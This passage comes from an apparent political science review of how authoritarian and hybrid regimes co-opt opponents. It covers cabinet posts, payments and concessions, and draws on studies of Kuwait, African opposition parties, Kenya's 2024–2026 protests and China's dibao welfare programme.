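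The seats often carry little influence over policy. Williamson and Magaloni quote Lust-Okar's later work on Jordan, which found that parliamentary candidates weren't competing over policy because many policy areas were closed to them. *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (Jensen 2012) collects similar observations from other specialists. One of them, Thomas Pepinsky, cites a saying from Suharto's Indonesia that a legislator's job was to "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid".

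Another contributor, Courtenay Conrad, notes that powerful opposition groups often refuse to take part in these legislatures. If the most determined opponents never accept seats, studies of those who do will mostly cover people who were already willing to cooperate, which may make seats look more effective than they are.

### Money or policy?

Some legislators want policy concessions as well as a salary. In *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, Tavana and York (2025) compared money and policy concessions as ways to win legislators' support in Kuwait, where a hereditary emir appoints the government but parliament has to approve laws. Ministers vote in parliament alongside its 50 elected members and almost always vote the same way, so their votes show the government's position. Tavana and York collected more than 150,000 individual votes on laws that passed between 1963 and 2016.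 Elected members who cast a vote sided with the ministers 92% of the time.

Bribes leave few records, so Tavana and York used oil revenue to estimate how much money the government could hand out. When revenue rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not exceptional amount, elected members' support for the government's position rose by 2.3 percentage points. To study policy, they looked at whether a member's ideological group had allies in the cabinet. One additional allied minister was associated with a 1.6-point rise in support. Both figures are small, but members opposed the government in only 8% of their votes to begin with.

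Members' support for a law rose by 5.3 points when an allied minister was responsible for its subject, but having allied ministers attend the vote did not increase support. Tavana and York take this as a sign that these ministers won their colleagues over by shaping bills in advance rather than by pressuring them in the chamber.

Members of ideological groups responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as other members did. They often wanted something specific. In 1996, for instance, Islamists in parliament worked with the government to pass a law ending co-education at Kuwait University, a change the government had repeatedly opposed. When a Shia Islamist became minister of public works in 2008, observers speculated that he would issue more permits for Shia congregation halls and that his group would support the government in return.

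The evidence about money is weaker than the evidence about ministers. People may be happier with their government when oil prices are high, whether or not anyone has bribed their representatives. Tavana and York controlled for inflation to account for this, but inflation only partly reflects how well people think the economy is doing. Direct payments can also be exposed. In 2011, Kuwaitis learned that millions of dollars had gone into the bank accounts of two elected members of parliament, and the outrage contributed to parliament's dissolution.

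If these results apply elsewhere, a ruler can't assume that cash will win over every opponent. He may have to change the law to win over someone who entered politics for that purpose. Kuwait's Islamists got something their supporters wanted, so their cooperation falls somewhere between co-optation and an ordinary concession. But the emir could still appoint and dismiss ministers as he liked.

### When inclusion strengthens an opponent

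A cabinet post can also help an opponent win. In Senegal, President Abdou Diouf brought several opposition politicians into his government, including Abdoulaye Wade. The ruling party had blocked the first post Diouf wanted to offer Wade because it seemed too powerful. Wade still entered the cabinet, and he used his experience as a minister to help him defeat Diouf in the 2000 presidential election. Arriola and colleagues consider this a real risk of co-optation, but they think most presidents can contain it because other opposition politicians split off to seek posts of their own.

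Moi's appointment of Odinga as a minister raised Odinga's profile and his party's spending, but it didn't keep him allied with Moi for long either. When Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor, Odinga left the government and joined an opposition alliance, which beat Kenyatta in 2002.

An entire party can escape a regime's control in this way. After Brazil's military took power in 1964, it reorganised politics into a party meant to always win and an official opposition. Scott Desposato, another of Jensen's contributors, recounts that so many politicians joined the winning side that some had to be asked to join the opposition. In 1968, Congress defied the military by refusing to lift the immunity of a deputy who had insulted the armed forces. The military jailed or expelled disloyal legislators and all but closed Congress for several years. But the official opposition still existed in 1974,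 when it made substantial gains as people voted for it to oppose the regime. A gradual transition to democracy then began.

Rivera (2017), in *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, suggests why admitting opponents has such mixed effects. He argues that legislatures help rulers prevent conflict, but opposition parties help people overcome the collective action problem and mobilise against the government, which gives rulers more reason to repress them. A ruler who wants to co-opt his opponents through parliament usually has to let them keep some kind of organisation.

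Wade and Odinga both wanted office, but it is less clear what their supporters gained while the two men were ministers. Movements that want a particular change face a harder choice about whether to accept posts. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward warned American organisers against institutional absorption, in which officials draw a movement's leaders into committees, consultations and jobs. They argued that poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, and that officials listen to their leaders only while it lasts. During the Depression, unemployed Americans won relief by besieging relief offices and resisting evictions. Their organisers then built a national body to lobby in Washington, and according to Piven and Cloward, the local groups could no longer cause disruption and so lost their influence.

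The sociologist Pablo Lapegna thinks accounts like this can make movements look too passive. In *Soybeans and Power* (2016), he describes peasants in northern Argentina who protested in 2003 after herbicides drifted from soybean fields onto their crops. They responded much more quietly to a similar incident in 2009. By then their leaders had allies in the national government and were obtaining resources for members who badly needed them. Lapegna argues that the leaders were balancing pressure from their allies against pressure from their members, and had not simply sold out. Markus Holdo, whose work with Bengtsson is discussed above, also argues that movements can work with the authorities and keep their independence.

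Lapegna argues persuasively that people who accept a government programme because their crops have failed haven't necessarily changed their minds about herbicides. But the case he studied also supports Piven and Cloward, because the peasants protested less when the harm came back. A government that wants less protest may not care whether a movement has abandoned its aims or only stopped acting on them.

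Piven and Cloward may be too pessimistic about what happens afterwards, since a movement that keeps its members and its own funding can return to protest if the government lets it down. But both sides draw on democracies, where a movement that has stopped protesting can still go to court, talk to the press or campaign against the government at the next election. Under an autocrat it has fewer alternatives, so losing the ability to disrupt probably harms it more. Odinga could leave Moi's cabinet and remain influential because he had kept a party that would follow him.

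## Why do some leaders and movements refuse?

Months after Togo's 2010 presidential election, thousands of members of the main opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, marched against their leader, Gilchrist Olympio. He had agreed to a deal that gave the party several cabinet posts under President Faure Gnassingbé. Gnassingbé's family had ruled for nearly half a century, and many of the party's supporters considered his victory fraudulent. The marchers carried signs reading "Down with the Traitors", and party members expelled Olympio over the deal. Gnassingbé had also tried to co-opt another opposition group, which publicly turned him down.

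Buckles (2017), in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, uses cases like this to argue that how much a regime must offer to co-opt an opposition leader depends on her party's activists. Activists bring people out to vote and protest, and they tell the leadership what people in their area want. A leader with no access to state money has few other resources. But activists work for the party because they oppose the regime, and some go to prison for it. If their leader accepts a ministry, they may leave or try to remove her.

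### How activists raise the price

In Buckles's model, the ruler starts each period (say, a year) by offering the opposition leader a share of the benefits of office. She can accept and join the government, or refuse and protest. Protesting forces the ruler to give up something, but she has to spend money and effort organising it.

The strength of the opposition leader's activist base is a number between 0 and 1, written *φ*. If she protests, *φ* is the chance that her party survives the repression that follows. If she joins the government, *φ* is the chance that her support collapses because the activists have left. A stronger base therefore makes protesting safer for her and joining the government riskier.

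Suppose protesting brings her *w* a year after costs, and let *β* again be the value of next year's money relative to this year's. She can expect a total of *w*/(1 − *βφ*) if she protests every year and *x*/(1 − *β* + *βφ*) if she accepts *x* every year. Her minimum price is the value of *x* that makes these totals equal, which is *w*(1 − *β* + *βφ*)/(1 − *βφ*).

For example, suppose the benefits of office are worth $100 million a year, protesting would win her $50 million of that at a cost of $10 million, and *β* is 0.9. With a weak base of 0.2, she would join the government for about $14 million a year. She would want $40 million with a base of 0.5 and $117 million with a base of 0.8, which is more than the ruler has. In this example, no deal is possible once the base is stronger than about 0.76.

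Below that point the ruler always prefers to pay, because a fight is costly for both of them. A strong base alone doesn't rule out a deal. If protesting would win only $25 million, the leader with a base of 0.8 would accept about $44 million. She refuses every offer only if her activists are strong and the ruler is vulnerable to protest.

A leader who would lose more than they gained by protesting would join the government for nothing. This may explain why rulers bring tiny parties into government. In 1997, Gabon's president made the leader of a party with 0.8% of parliamentary seats his vice president, and kept him for 12 years. Politicians set up "briefcase parties" mainly to obtain patronage, but Buckles also points out that these parties get the worst deals because they have no activists to make them threatening.

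The model assumes that nothing the ruler offers can win the activists over. This assumption fits a deal that consists only of ministries, but it fits a policy concession less well, since the followers of Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood or Kuwait's Islamists might have been pleased with what their leaders obtained. Buckles also considers leaders who join a government temporarily, to save money and protect their activists from repression until the ruler is weaker. Such a leader would accept a smaller offer, which the ruler might later regret making.

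### When the leader has rivals

In a party with one dominant leader, activists who dislike a deal can only leave. If the party has other prominent politicians, activists can stay and help one of them take over. In an extended version of Buckles's model, the presence of these rivals often means that a smaller offer is enough to co-opt the leader, even though they could replace her.

A rival who takes over the movement with the activists' support has to keep protesting, because they won't tolerate another deal with the government. He therefore wants the leadership only if the activists are strong enough both to win it for him and to survive the repression that follows. If they aren't, he stays loyal to the current leader. The activists then have nobody to back against her, and she can join the government at little risk.

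In the example above, the leader of a party with a base of 0.5 wanted $40 million. She would accept about $7 million if she had a rival who wouldn't challenge her, but she would want $80 million if the rival would. The ruler won't pay that much because her successor may resume the protests. If protests cost him $10 million a year on top of what he concedes, he would pay at most about $22 million, so there is no deal. The rival would challenge her if a leadership fight cost him $20 million, but not if it cost him $40 million.

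Divided leadership can therefore make co-optation easier or harder. *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (2017), the published article on the model, emphasizes how well parties with a single leader resist co-optation. The dissertation puts more weight on parties that have both a strong base and internal rivals. The two are compatible because a single leader is harder to co-opt than a leader with rivals when activists are moderately strong, but easier when they are very strong.

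### Do organised parties refuse more often?

To test the model, Buckles gathered data on opposition parties with at least one seat in parliament in about 20 non-democratic African countries between 1990 and 2014. His definition of non-democracy is broad enough to include Botswana and South Africa. He recorded whether each party had a cabinet minister in each year, and found that it did in 296 of 1,741 cases, or 17%.

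Refusals are difficult to study because most offers are private. If a party has no minister, its leader may have turned down a post or the ruler may never have offered one. Buckles used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether the ruler makes an offer and whether the leader accepts it. To separate the two decisions, Buckles assumed that some conditions affect only one of them, such as a party's size for the offer and its organisation for the leader's response.

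Buckles estimates that leaders of well-organised parties were about 10% less likely to accept a post. Leaders of poorly organised parties who had deputies were about 10% more likely to accept. Having both deputies and a strong organisation made leaders less likely to accept, as the model predicts, but this result is borderline. It has no clear statistical support when he uses past splits in the party instead of deputies as the sign of a divided leadership.

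The evidence on organisation has weaknesses too. Buckles counted a party as well organised if a directory listed a street address for its headquarters, or a less exact address plus a phone number, email address or website. A party with very few activists could meet that standard. And a ruler who expects a refusal may not make an offer, as Buckles's own theory predicts for parties with strong activists and internal rivals. Organisation would then affect the ruler's decision as well as the leader's.

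Kavasoglu (2022), in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, used better measures. Experts rated how widespread each party's local branches were, how many activists it had, how close it was to bodies such as unions and churches, and how far its leader shared decisions with lower ranks. The study covers 316 parties that won more than 5% of the vote in 63 autocracies with multiparty elections between 1970 and 2019. Rulers were less likely to co-opt parties that had extensive organisations or whose leaders shared decisions. Both patterns were stronger when the party differed more from the ruling party on economic policy or commitment to democracy.

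Kavasoglu found co-optation in 233 of 586 observations, about 40%, compared with Buckles's 17%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because Kavasoglu also counted parties that allied with the ruler before an election, supported his campaign informally or backed most of his policies. Kavasoglu counted a party for a whole parliamentary term if it did any of these things during that term.

Buckles and Kavasoglu both find that well-organised parties are harder to co-opt. Their findings on leadership seem to conflict because they measured different things. Buckles finds that deputies can make a deal more likely, whereas Kavasoglu finds that shared decision-making makes one less likely. A party may list a secretary-general who has no say in anything and can't stop the leader from joining the government. Whether the leader needs anyone's approval probably matters more than whether the party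 has deputies.

Some of the association may also reflect reverse causation, since a party can lose activists by joining a government. Zimbabwe's Movement for Democratic Change shared power with the regime after the stolen elections of 2008. Its activist base eroded, and it lost heavily at the next election. Kavasoglu controlled for how often a ruler had co-opted each party before, which partly addresses this problem.

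Buckles also tested whether cabinet posts kept parties from protesting. Parties in the cabinet organised protests in 4% of the years he observed, and parties outside it did so in 5.5%. He presents this in his dissertation's abstract as evidence that appointments reduce protest, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps more importantly, opposition parties led only about a fifth of the anti-government protests he recorded, so a ruler who had co-opted every opposition party could still have faced the rest.

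### Kenya after June 2024

Kenya is a recent example of a president co-opting opposition parties while facing protesters who don't belong to them. It is not clearly an autocracy. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, place 1990s Kenya among regimes whose elections are competitive but unfair, but in 2002 voters rejected President Moi's chosen successor. Mitullah, Otele and Kanyinga (2026), in *What Gen Z protests reveal about Kenya’s democracy*, treat the country as a democracy that has survived repeated setbacks, although they accuse President William Ruto of intimidating critics and attacking the courts.

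In June 2024, young Kenyans used X and TikTok to organise protests against a finance bill that would have taxed bread, cooking oil and fuel. Earlier protest movements had relied on opposition parties or ethnic blocs, but this one had no formal leaders and drew people from across ethnic groups. On 25 June, protesters stormed parliament. President William Ruto withdrew the bill and dismissed almost his entire cabinet.

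Ruto then began to bring in the opposition. According to DW's *Kenya's youthful protesters unimpressed by cabinet changes* (2024), his new nominees in July included six of the ministers he had just dismissed and four senior allies of Raila Odinga, whom he had beaten in the 2022 election. One of these allies, John Mbadi, took over the Treasury, and the other three got energy, mining and cooperatives. In January 2025, Ruto appointed three more ministers from other opposition parties. In March 2025, he and Odinga signed a formal cooperation pact, which lasted until after Odinga's death that October.

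These appointments did much to tame the party opposition. Kamau (2025), in *Broad based CSs*, writes that after a year in office the former critics had become the fiercest defenders of Ruto's policies. Some Kenyans had hoped the new ministers would restrain the government from inside, but Mbadi listed the loss of the 2024 finance bill among the difficulties the economy had faced.

The protesters rejected the deal immediately. Judy Achieng, who works for a youth-led organisation, told DW that appointing opposition politicians was condescending because the protest was "citizen-led". Hassan Khannenje, the director of a think tank, predicted that the appointments might calm some opposition leaders without stopping the protests.

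He turned out to be right. In June and July 2025, a few months after the pact, Kenyans returned to the streets to commemorate those killed the year before and mark the anniversary of the country's 1990 pro-democracy protests. Kamau quotes an analysis in which PeaceRep, a research consortium, describes another round of bloodshed and accuses the government of portraying peaceful demonstrators as terrorists and coup plotters.

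Buckles's model may explain why Odinga could make a deal with Ruto on acceptable terms. The young protesters weren't activists in Odinga's party, so they couldn't punish him by leaving it. But for the same reason, he couldn't get them to go home, so Ruto had secured the cooperation of a party that didn't control the protest. Buckles notes something similar in the Arab Spring, when activists who had lost faith in co-opted opposition parties helped remove the rulers of Egypt and Tunisia.

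### Why the streets were quiet in 2026

The second anniversary, on 25 June 2026, was much quieter. Only dozens of people marched, under heavy security, according to Reuters' *Kenyans march to mark anniversary of deadly 2024 anti-government protests* (2026). Many others changed their profile pictures or shared tributes online.

Police had made it very hard to protest in Nairobi. allAfrica's *Bringing Guns and Tanks to a Knife Fight* (2026) describes police roadblocks on four main roads into the city and a business district sealed off to prevent anyone from gathering. AFP's *Kenya police turn out in force on protest anniversary* (2026) reports that police also fired tear gas, and cites a watchdog's count of 127 people killed since 2024.

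In *Dead or evolving?*, Mutura (2026) interviewed activists who disagreed about what the silence meant. Wesley Masongo, a student leader who took part in 2024, thought the movement had lost momentum by failing to turn public anger into lasting gains. Davis Malombe, who heads the Kenya Human Rights Commission, said young people were still organising but were appearing in person less because of the danger. Three of the activists said they had survived abduction, and one of them, Mwabili Mwagodi, had since moved much of his campaigning online.

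Repression seems to have done more than Ruto's deals with the opposition to keep the streets quiet in 2026. He had made his appointments and signed the pact by March 2025, yet people still protested that June, so the deals can't explain the later quiet on their own. By 2026, protesters had been through a second summer of killings, and on the day itself police kept them out of the city centre.

Co-optation may still have contributed, because many young activists felt that established politicians had used their protest to get into government. That could discourage people as easily as anger them. The protesters had also lost a strong opposition party that might have taken up their demands in parliament. Fatigue is even harder to measure, since nobody can tell from an empty street whether people stayed home because they were tired or afraid.

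Later events make general exhaustion less likely. On 13 September 2026, tens of thousands of people attended a rally in Nairobi called by Linda Mwananchi (Swahili for "protect the citizen"). allAfrica's *Les contestataires bandent les muscles à Nairobi* (2026) describes the rally as festive and calm, and as a continuation of the 2024 revolt. The rally put pressure on Ruto less than a year before the August 2027 presidential election. But attending a peaceful rally before an election is much less dangerous than marching on parliament, so the turnout doesn't show that people had lost their fear.

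### Is a movement safer without leaders?

Kenyan activists prefer to call their movement "leaderful", meaning that leadership is shared through decentralised networks rather than absent. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 also organised without formal leaders. The main attraction of this structure is that a ruler has nobody to appoint to his cabinet and nobody whose arrest would end the protests. It may also help a movement reach people who would never follow a politician from another party or ethnic group. Peter Muteti, a prominent protester in 2024, told Mutura that keeping plans private stops politicians from preparing for them.

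Masongo thinks this cost the movement its best opportunity. He says young people held "the trump card" after Ruto withdrew the bill, dismissed his ministers and promised to talk to them. They could have demanded institutional reforms or real representation in government. Instead, many used the hashtag #NoDialogue to campaign against any talks, and Odinga stepped in to negotiate.

Ruto probably wouldn't have kept such a bargain. He brought back six dismissed ministers within weeks, and Mitullah and colleagues write that moving former ministers into other senior posts set off new protests. But a movement with recognised negotiators would at least have had a specific promise to hold him to. Without them, protesters could reject what Ruto did, but nobody could set terms on their behalf or decide when he had met them.

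The ruler has a similar problem, because nobody can promise him that the protests will stop if he gives way. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* presents a theory that divided opposition movements create more commitment and information problems when they bargain with a state. The theory is about civil war, but its reasoning also applies to a leaderless crowd. A president who has nobody to make a deal with may grant a concession to the whole movement, as Ruto did when he withdrew the bill, or he may decide that only force is likely to work. Protecting a movement from co-optation can therefore expose it to more repression.

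Even in a movement without formal leaders, some people matter more than others. They have large followings online, raise money or know whom to call, and the authorities can notice them. Muteti says that abductors took him after the 2024 protests. He is now running for parliament because he believes the movement needs allies inside institutions. Mitullah and colleagues list digital surveillance alongside abductions among the government's methods against its critics. A state that can identify informal leaders in order to threaten them can also offer them jobs, and software might make them easier to identify.

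An informal leader may even be easier to buy off than Olympio was, because no party can expel her and her followers may not find out about a private payment. But she may have less to offer in return, because if her followers can organise without her, they don't need her permission to return to the streets. Masongo believes that thousands of young Kenyans could do so within a week.

Malombe thinks decentralisation is both the movement's greatest strength and its greatest limitation. It protects people from arrest or worse, but he thinks a movement that appears only at strategic moments will have a short-lived effect. Masongo wants a team that can negotiate for the movement while protests continue. If its members had to answer to the protesters, the team would resemble the parties that Kavasoglu found hardest to co-opt, which have leaders but don't let them decide alone. But the team would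 have to work in public, and few people may be willing to join as long as organisers fear abduction.

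## Do concessions and payments quiet protest?

Rulers who make a concession to a whole crowd, as Ruto did by withdrawing the finance bill, hope that the protesters will go home, but they don't always. In Algeria in 2019, mass protests continued after President Abdelaziz Bouteflika gave up his plan to run for a fifth term. Scholars have often assumed that protesters will leave after a concession, and some have treated the concession as the end of the protest without checking whether they did.

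### The week after a concession

Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied 2,587 anti-government protests in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012, using a dataset that records how the government responded to each protest. They grouped the protests into 1,194 episodes, each made up of protests in the same small area with no more than seven days between them. They chose seven days because many movements gather weekly, as protesters in the Arab world did after Friday prayers.

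One study counted the government's concessions in each week of protest and then the protests in the same area over the next seven days. Each concession was associated with 40% more protests.

The 40% increase starts from a small number, because most weeks of protest in the data had no protest the week after. In the simplest version of the model, which includes only concessions, about 0.27 protests follow a week without a concession and about 0.41 follow a week with one. Leuschner and Hellmeier also counted protests rather than people, so the extra protests may have drawn smaller crowds.

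Their broad definition of a concession covers accepting the protesters' demands in full, taking a practical step towards cooperation, making a conciliatory statement, and "neutral" responses such as asking a third party to help resolve the dispute. About 20% of government responses met this definition, and most of those were neutral. Governments fully accepted the demands in fewer than 2% of protests. The 40% figure therefore mainly describes what happens after weak or ambiguous gestures. The other kinds of concession were too rare to estimate their separate effects reliably.

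### Do long protests simply win more concessions?

In a second dataset that Leuschner and Hellmeier examined, about one protest in ten won a concession. Those protests lasted almost seven days on average, compared with two for the rest. This difference could easily arise even if concessions had no effect on how long protests last, because a government has more time to give in to a longer protest.

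Looking only at the week after a concession removes part of this problem. Leuschner and Hellmeier also adjusted for the size of the protests, the demands, violence on both sides and the amount of protest in the previous week. Their strictest version compared weeks within the same area and year. The increase stayed between 37% and 40%.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in protest after the first concession in each episode with the change over the same period in places where the government had not conceded. Before adjustment, a first concession was associated with about one extra protest a week. After adjusting for the characteristics of the protests and for earlier protest, the figure fell to 0.38, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

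The similarity between 0.38 and 0.33, the coefficient behind Leuschner and Hellmeier's main result, means little, although they find it reassuring. The 0.38 is a number of protests, while the 0.33 is the logarithm of a ratio and means multiplying the number of protests by about 1.4.

A government may also have information about the coming week that isn't in the data. If informers report on Friday that the unions will join the protests on Monday, the government may concede over the weekend, and the protests will grow even if the concession encouraged no one. Leuschner and Hellmeier accept that they can't completely rule this out.

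The result may also reflect the sample, which contains more protests from the Arab uprisings of 2011 and 2012 than from any other period. Interim governments made most of the concessions. An interim government that has just replaced a dictator is unusually weak, and people may push it harder than they would push an established ruler. Leuschner and Hellmeier found no evidence that the effect depended on the type of regime. Still, their result is better evidence that concessions often fail to end protests than that concessions cause 40% more protests.

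### Why people stay on the streets

Leuschner and Hellmeier offer two explanations. The first is that demands grow during a protest. Autocrats repress the unions and associations that would normally collect people's complaints into a programme, and preference falsification hides how many people share those complaints. When a large protest breaks out, people meet, discover how unhappy others are and begin to ask for more, so an offer that would have satisfied most of them in the first week may satisfy few by the third.

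In the data, protesters' demands were more varied and changeable in weeks when the government conceded. This fits the explanation, but a protest that attracts many different groups may also be more likely to frighten a government into conceding.

The second explanation is the commitment problem. Restarting a protest is usually harder than keeping one going, so protesters who doubt a government's promise may stay until it has delivered. A concession can also make the government look weak, which encourages people to ask for more. In *The Causes and Consequences of Government Concessions to Protests*, Leuschner calls concessions "ambiguous signals of success" because protesters can't be sure they have won and the government can't be sure it has satisfied them.

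Leuschner and Hellmeier illustrate both explanations with Hong Kong in 2019. Protesters first wanted the government to withdraw a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. After weeks of demonstrations, they had five demands, including popular elections and investigations into police violence. The government postponed and then withdrew the bill, but the protests continued, partly because people feared that the authorities would pass it later. In 2020, a new security law allowed extradition to the mainland.

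The protesters were right to distrust the promise. But by the time the government withdrew the bill, that met only one of their five demands, so the case can't show whether they would have gone home if it had withdrawn the bill at the start.

### When concessions work

Several studies suggest the opposite. As Leuschner and Hellmeier summarise it, Hummel's *Sideways Concessions and Individual Decisions to Protest* (2019) found that concessions in Kyrgyzstan kept protest from spreading even when they were unrelated to the original complaint. Such a concession resembles nonexclusive co-optation, because it gives people something without addressing their grievance.

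Inclán (2009) studied protests by the Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in southern Mexico, and did not find that protests increased after the government made procedural concessions. This contradicts the idea that concessions always encourage protest, but it doesn't show that concessions reduce protest.

Cunningham's 2011 study of separatist movements found that governments were more likely to concede to internally divided movements. A concession can widen the division by satisfying some factions and not others. But the divided movements also tended to respond more violently to concessions, so a government that splits a movement this way may face fewer but more dangerous opponents.

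De Vogel and Sun explain in *Concessions and Protest Demobilization* how even a promise the ruler later breaks can end protests. In their model, moderates value the promise itself as a symbol, while radicals care only about reforms the ruler carries out. Neither group is large enough to force him to keep the promise on its own.

Suppose it takes 10,000 people on the streets to make a ruler keep a promise, and 6,000 moderates and 5,000 radicals are protesting. If he promises a new constitution and 2,000 moderates go home satisfied, only 9,000 people remain. The radicals trust him no more than before, but they can no longer force him to keep his promise, so they go home too, and he can then break it.

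De Vogel and Sun illustrate the model with Morocco's February 20 movement. They add that concessions lose their effect as moderates lose trust in the ruler. This may explain some of the disagreement with Leuschner and Hellmeier, since a ruler who has already broken several promises is unlikely to satisfy even the moderates with another.

Protesters' goals probably matter as well. *When elites concede* (2024), a study of Mexico, argues that concessions can get people off the streets when they aren't seeking a revolution. In Leuschner and Hellmeier's data, protesters who wanted to replace the regime received the fewest concessions and the most violence.

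Local deals can also create new complaints. *Concessions and Broken Promises*, which draws on records of 2,789 social and economic protests in Iran between 2012 and 2021, reports that protesters often gained concessions. It warns that officials who bargain with one protest at a time may divide the protests but then create grievances that lead to larger demands.

*The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how individuals react to a government's response to protest. In March 2024, 2,427 people in Argentina read about an imaginary protest against a bill. Some read that the government had ignored the protesters, some that it had met part of their demands, and some that it had met them in full. A control group read only the basic story. Participants then rated their emotions and said how likely they were to join the next protest.

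All three responses made people less angry than the control group, and less angry people were less willing to protest. Ignoring the protesters also reduced people's hope, and that too made them less willing to protest. Ignoring a protest may therefore work better for a government than the first two mechanisms suggest, at least before the protest has grown large.

Apart from their effect on anger, partial concessions also made people more willing to join the next protest. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides, since the same offer can calm people down and give them a reason to protest again.

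Random assignment gives the experiment a clear advantage over Leuschner and Hellmeier's data, because the protests it described differed only in whether they won concessions. But the participants were citizens of a democracy reacting to a story in which the police left protesters alone. They also had no past experience with the imaginary government that might make them doubt its promises. And because the experiment didn't assign emotions at random, it can't establish that lower anger caused the drop in their willingness to protest.

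### Paying people who might cause trouble

A government can also give material benefits to the particular people it worries about. China's Minimum Livelihood Guarantee (*dibao*) pays cash to households below an income line. The political scientist Jennifer Pan found that officials in some neighbourhoods also steer it towards poor residents they consider likely to disturb social order.

In *Buying Inertia* (2015), Pan examined how this affects everyone else. Between March and June 2013, her team surveyed the committees that run neighbourhood programmes in Hangzhou, Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Xi'an, and 97 of the 100 neighbourhoods they approached took part. Outsiders can't tell which recipients officials regard as a threat, so Pan used former prisoners as a proxy, since in China they include people punished for protesting or petitioning the authorities.

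The team asked committee members an open question about the main challenges of running the programme, and two people sorted the answers into categories. Pan then estimated how likely a committee was to name residents' complaints as a challenge, adjusting for income and other neighbourhood characteristics.

| Who receives the benefit | Chance that complaints are a major challenge if they do | Chance if they don't |
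|---|---|---|
| Former prisoners | 55% | 20% |
| Disabled people | 21% | 32% (no clear difference) |

The contrast with disabled recipients suggests that residents objected to who got the money rather than to welfare in general. In Qingdao, where Pan also interviewed committees, residents complained that the state was rewarding criminals while ordinary citizens got nothing.

The estimate is imprecise because only 12 of the 78 neighbourhoods that described their recipients had former prisoners among them. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 64 percentage points. Former prisoners are also an imperfect substitute for activists. Most of the committees willing to name a crime said it was drug use, and residents may have resented payments to drug users for reasons that would not apply to a popular activist.

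Complaining to a committee is also different from protesting. Pan had no measure of disruption in these neighbourhoods, and she could not discern any difference in it from her conversations with committees. Residents were resentful, but officials seem to have coped with it.

*Triggering Backlash*, a chapter of Pan's 2020 book *Welfare for Autocrats*, uses social media posts to identify protests across Chinese cities. Cities that gave more of these benefits to targeted people had more protests about welfare, and their residents trusted the government less. The protests remained small and local. Cities with more unrest may have had more reason to target benefits, so the comparison can't establish which came first.

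Another chapter, *Repressing with Social Assistance*, looks at the recipients. The benefits may not have made them less likely to protest on average. They did help deter particular activities when officials were monitoring the recipients closely, but may have had little effect without the monitoring.

### When payment teaches people to protest

Pan also recounts cases in which officials paid people who had caused trouble. According to a 2012 study by Chen, military veterans in one county of Jiangxi province petitioned together in 2006, and the county gave each of them 100 yuan a month. When they petitioned again the next year, the county doubled the payment and added an automatic rise of 15% a year.

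The veterans concluded that they would never have received anything without petitioning. In 2010, thousands of them gathered in the provincial capital to demand benefits, and local officials took them home, treated them to food and drink, and promised more. One man who had worked for the government for six months in the 1960s saw a veteran from his village succeed and decided to petition too.

In an experiment described in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2014), Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and governments were more likely to respond when a request threatened collective action. Anyone who learns this has a reason to threaten a protest, even if they had no plans to hold one.

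Pan argues that officials try to avoid this problem by paying people before they cause trouble, rather than right after. Few people would go to prison to collect a welfare payment on release. Officials can also point to the programme's complicated eligibility rules when someone asks why a neighbour got the money. But neighbourhoods post recipients' names on public noticeboards to show that the system is fair, which also lets residents see who has received special treatment.

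### What changes when the offer is private

A visible concession, such as withdrawing a bill, can start an information cascade by suggesting that the ruler is weaker than people thought. In a cascade, people draw conclusions from what others do and act on them, which then influences still more people. Kishishita, Takagi and Tung (2019), in *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies*, use this kind of reasoning to explain Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform.

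If the ruler instead pays an organiser privately, the rest of the population learns nothing about the ruler's strength. Other activists don't discover that protesting can earn them money, and residents can't resent a payment they don't know about. A private offer could therefore quiet protest where a public concession would encourage more of it.

A secret payment also lacks some of the advantages of a public concession. In de Vogel and Sun's model, moderates go home because the ruler has promised them something. A secret payment to their organiser gives them no such reason and doesn't reduce their anger. It also can't tempt other politicians to break ranks, as the African cabinet appointments did. Evidence on whether public concessions work therefore doesn't show whether private payments do.

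If the payments in Jiangxi had been secret, the man from the veteran's village might not have copied him, but the veterans themselves would still have known that petitioning worked. An organiser paid in secret can also come back for more, as a minister can, but the ruler can then threaten to expose the first payment. He couldn't make that threat against a minister whose appointment was public.

Hiding many payments is also much harder than hiding one. Suppose each deal has a 5% chance of becoming public in a given year, independently of the others. One deal will probably stay hidden that year, but if the ruler pays 20 people, the chance that at least one deal comes out is 64%. Once one does, people may suspect every organiser who has recently gone quiet, including those who never took any money. That suspicion would damage the movement's trust in its leaders, but the exposure would also cause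 a public scandal, as happened in Kuwait.

### The deals nobody records

To find out whether private payments quiet protest, researchers would need to know whom a government approached, what it offered, who accepted, and what similar movements did when nobody received an offer. Governments have reasons to keep these offers secret, and recipients have even stronger ones. When records do become public, it is often because a regime has fallen, so they tend to describe rulers whose methods eventually failed to keep them in power.

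The cases that become public are a biased sample because they overrepresent failed attempts. An activist who refuses a bribe can gain respect by announcing it, and a deal that breaks down may end in accusations. An activist who accepts has every reason to keep quiet, so when a deal works, the organiser just seems to have lost interest in politics.

The evidence can be badly distorted if failed secret offers are more likely to become public than successful ones. For example, a ruler might make 100 secret offers, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. If one in 20 of the successes and half of the failures become public, observers will know of 3 successes and 20 failures. They would conclude that secret offers work 13% of the time, rather than 60%.

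Other errors make co-optation look more effective than it is. Movements often fade because people are tired, frightened or busy, but disappointed supporters may decide that someone paid off the leaders. A government can encourage such rumours without paying anyone. An organiser can also take the money and do nothing in return, which neither side would want to reveal.

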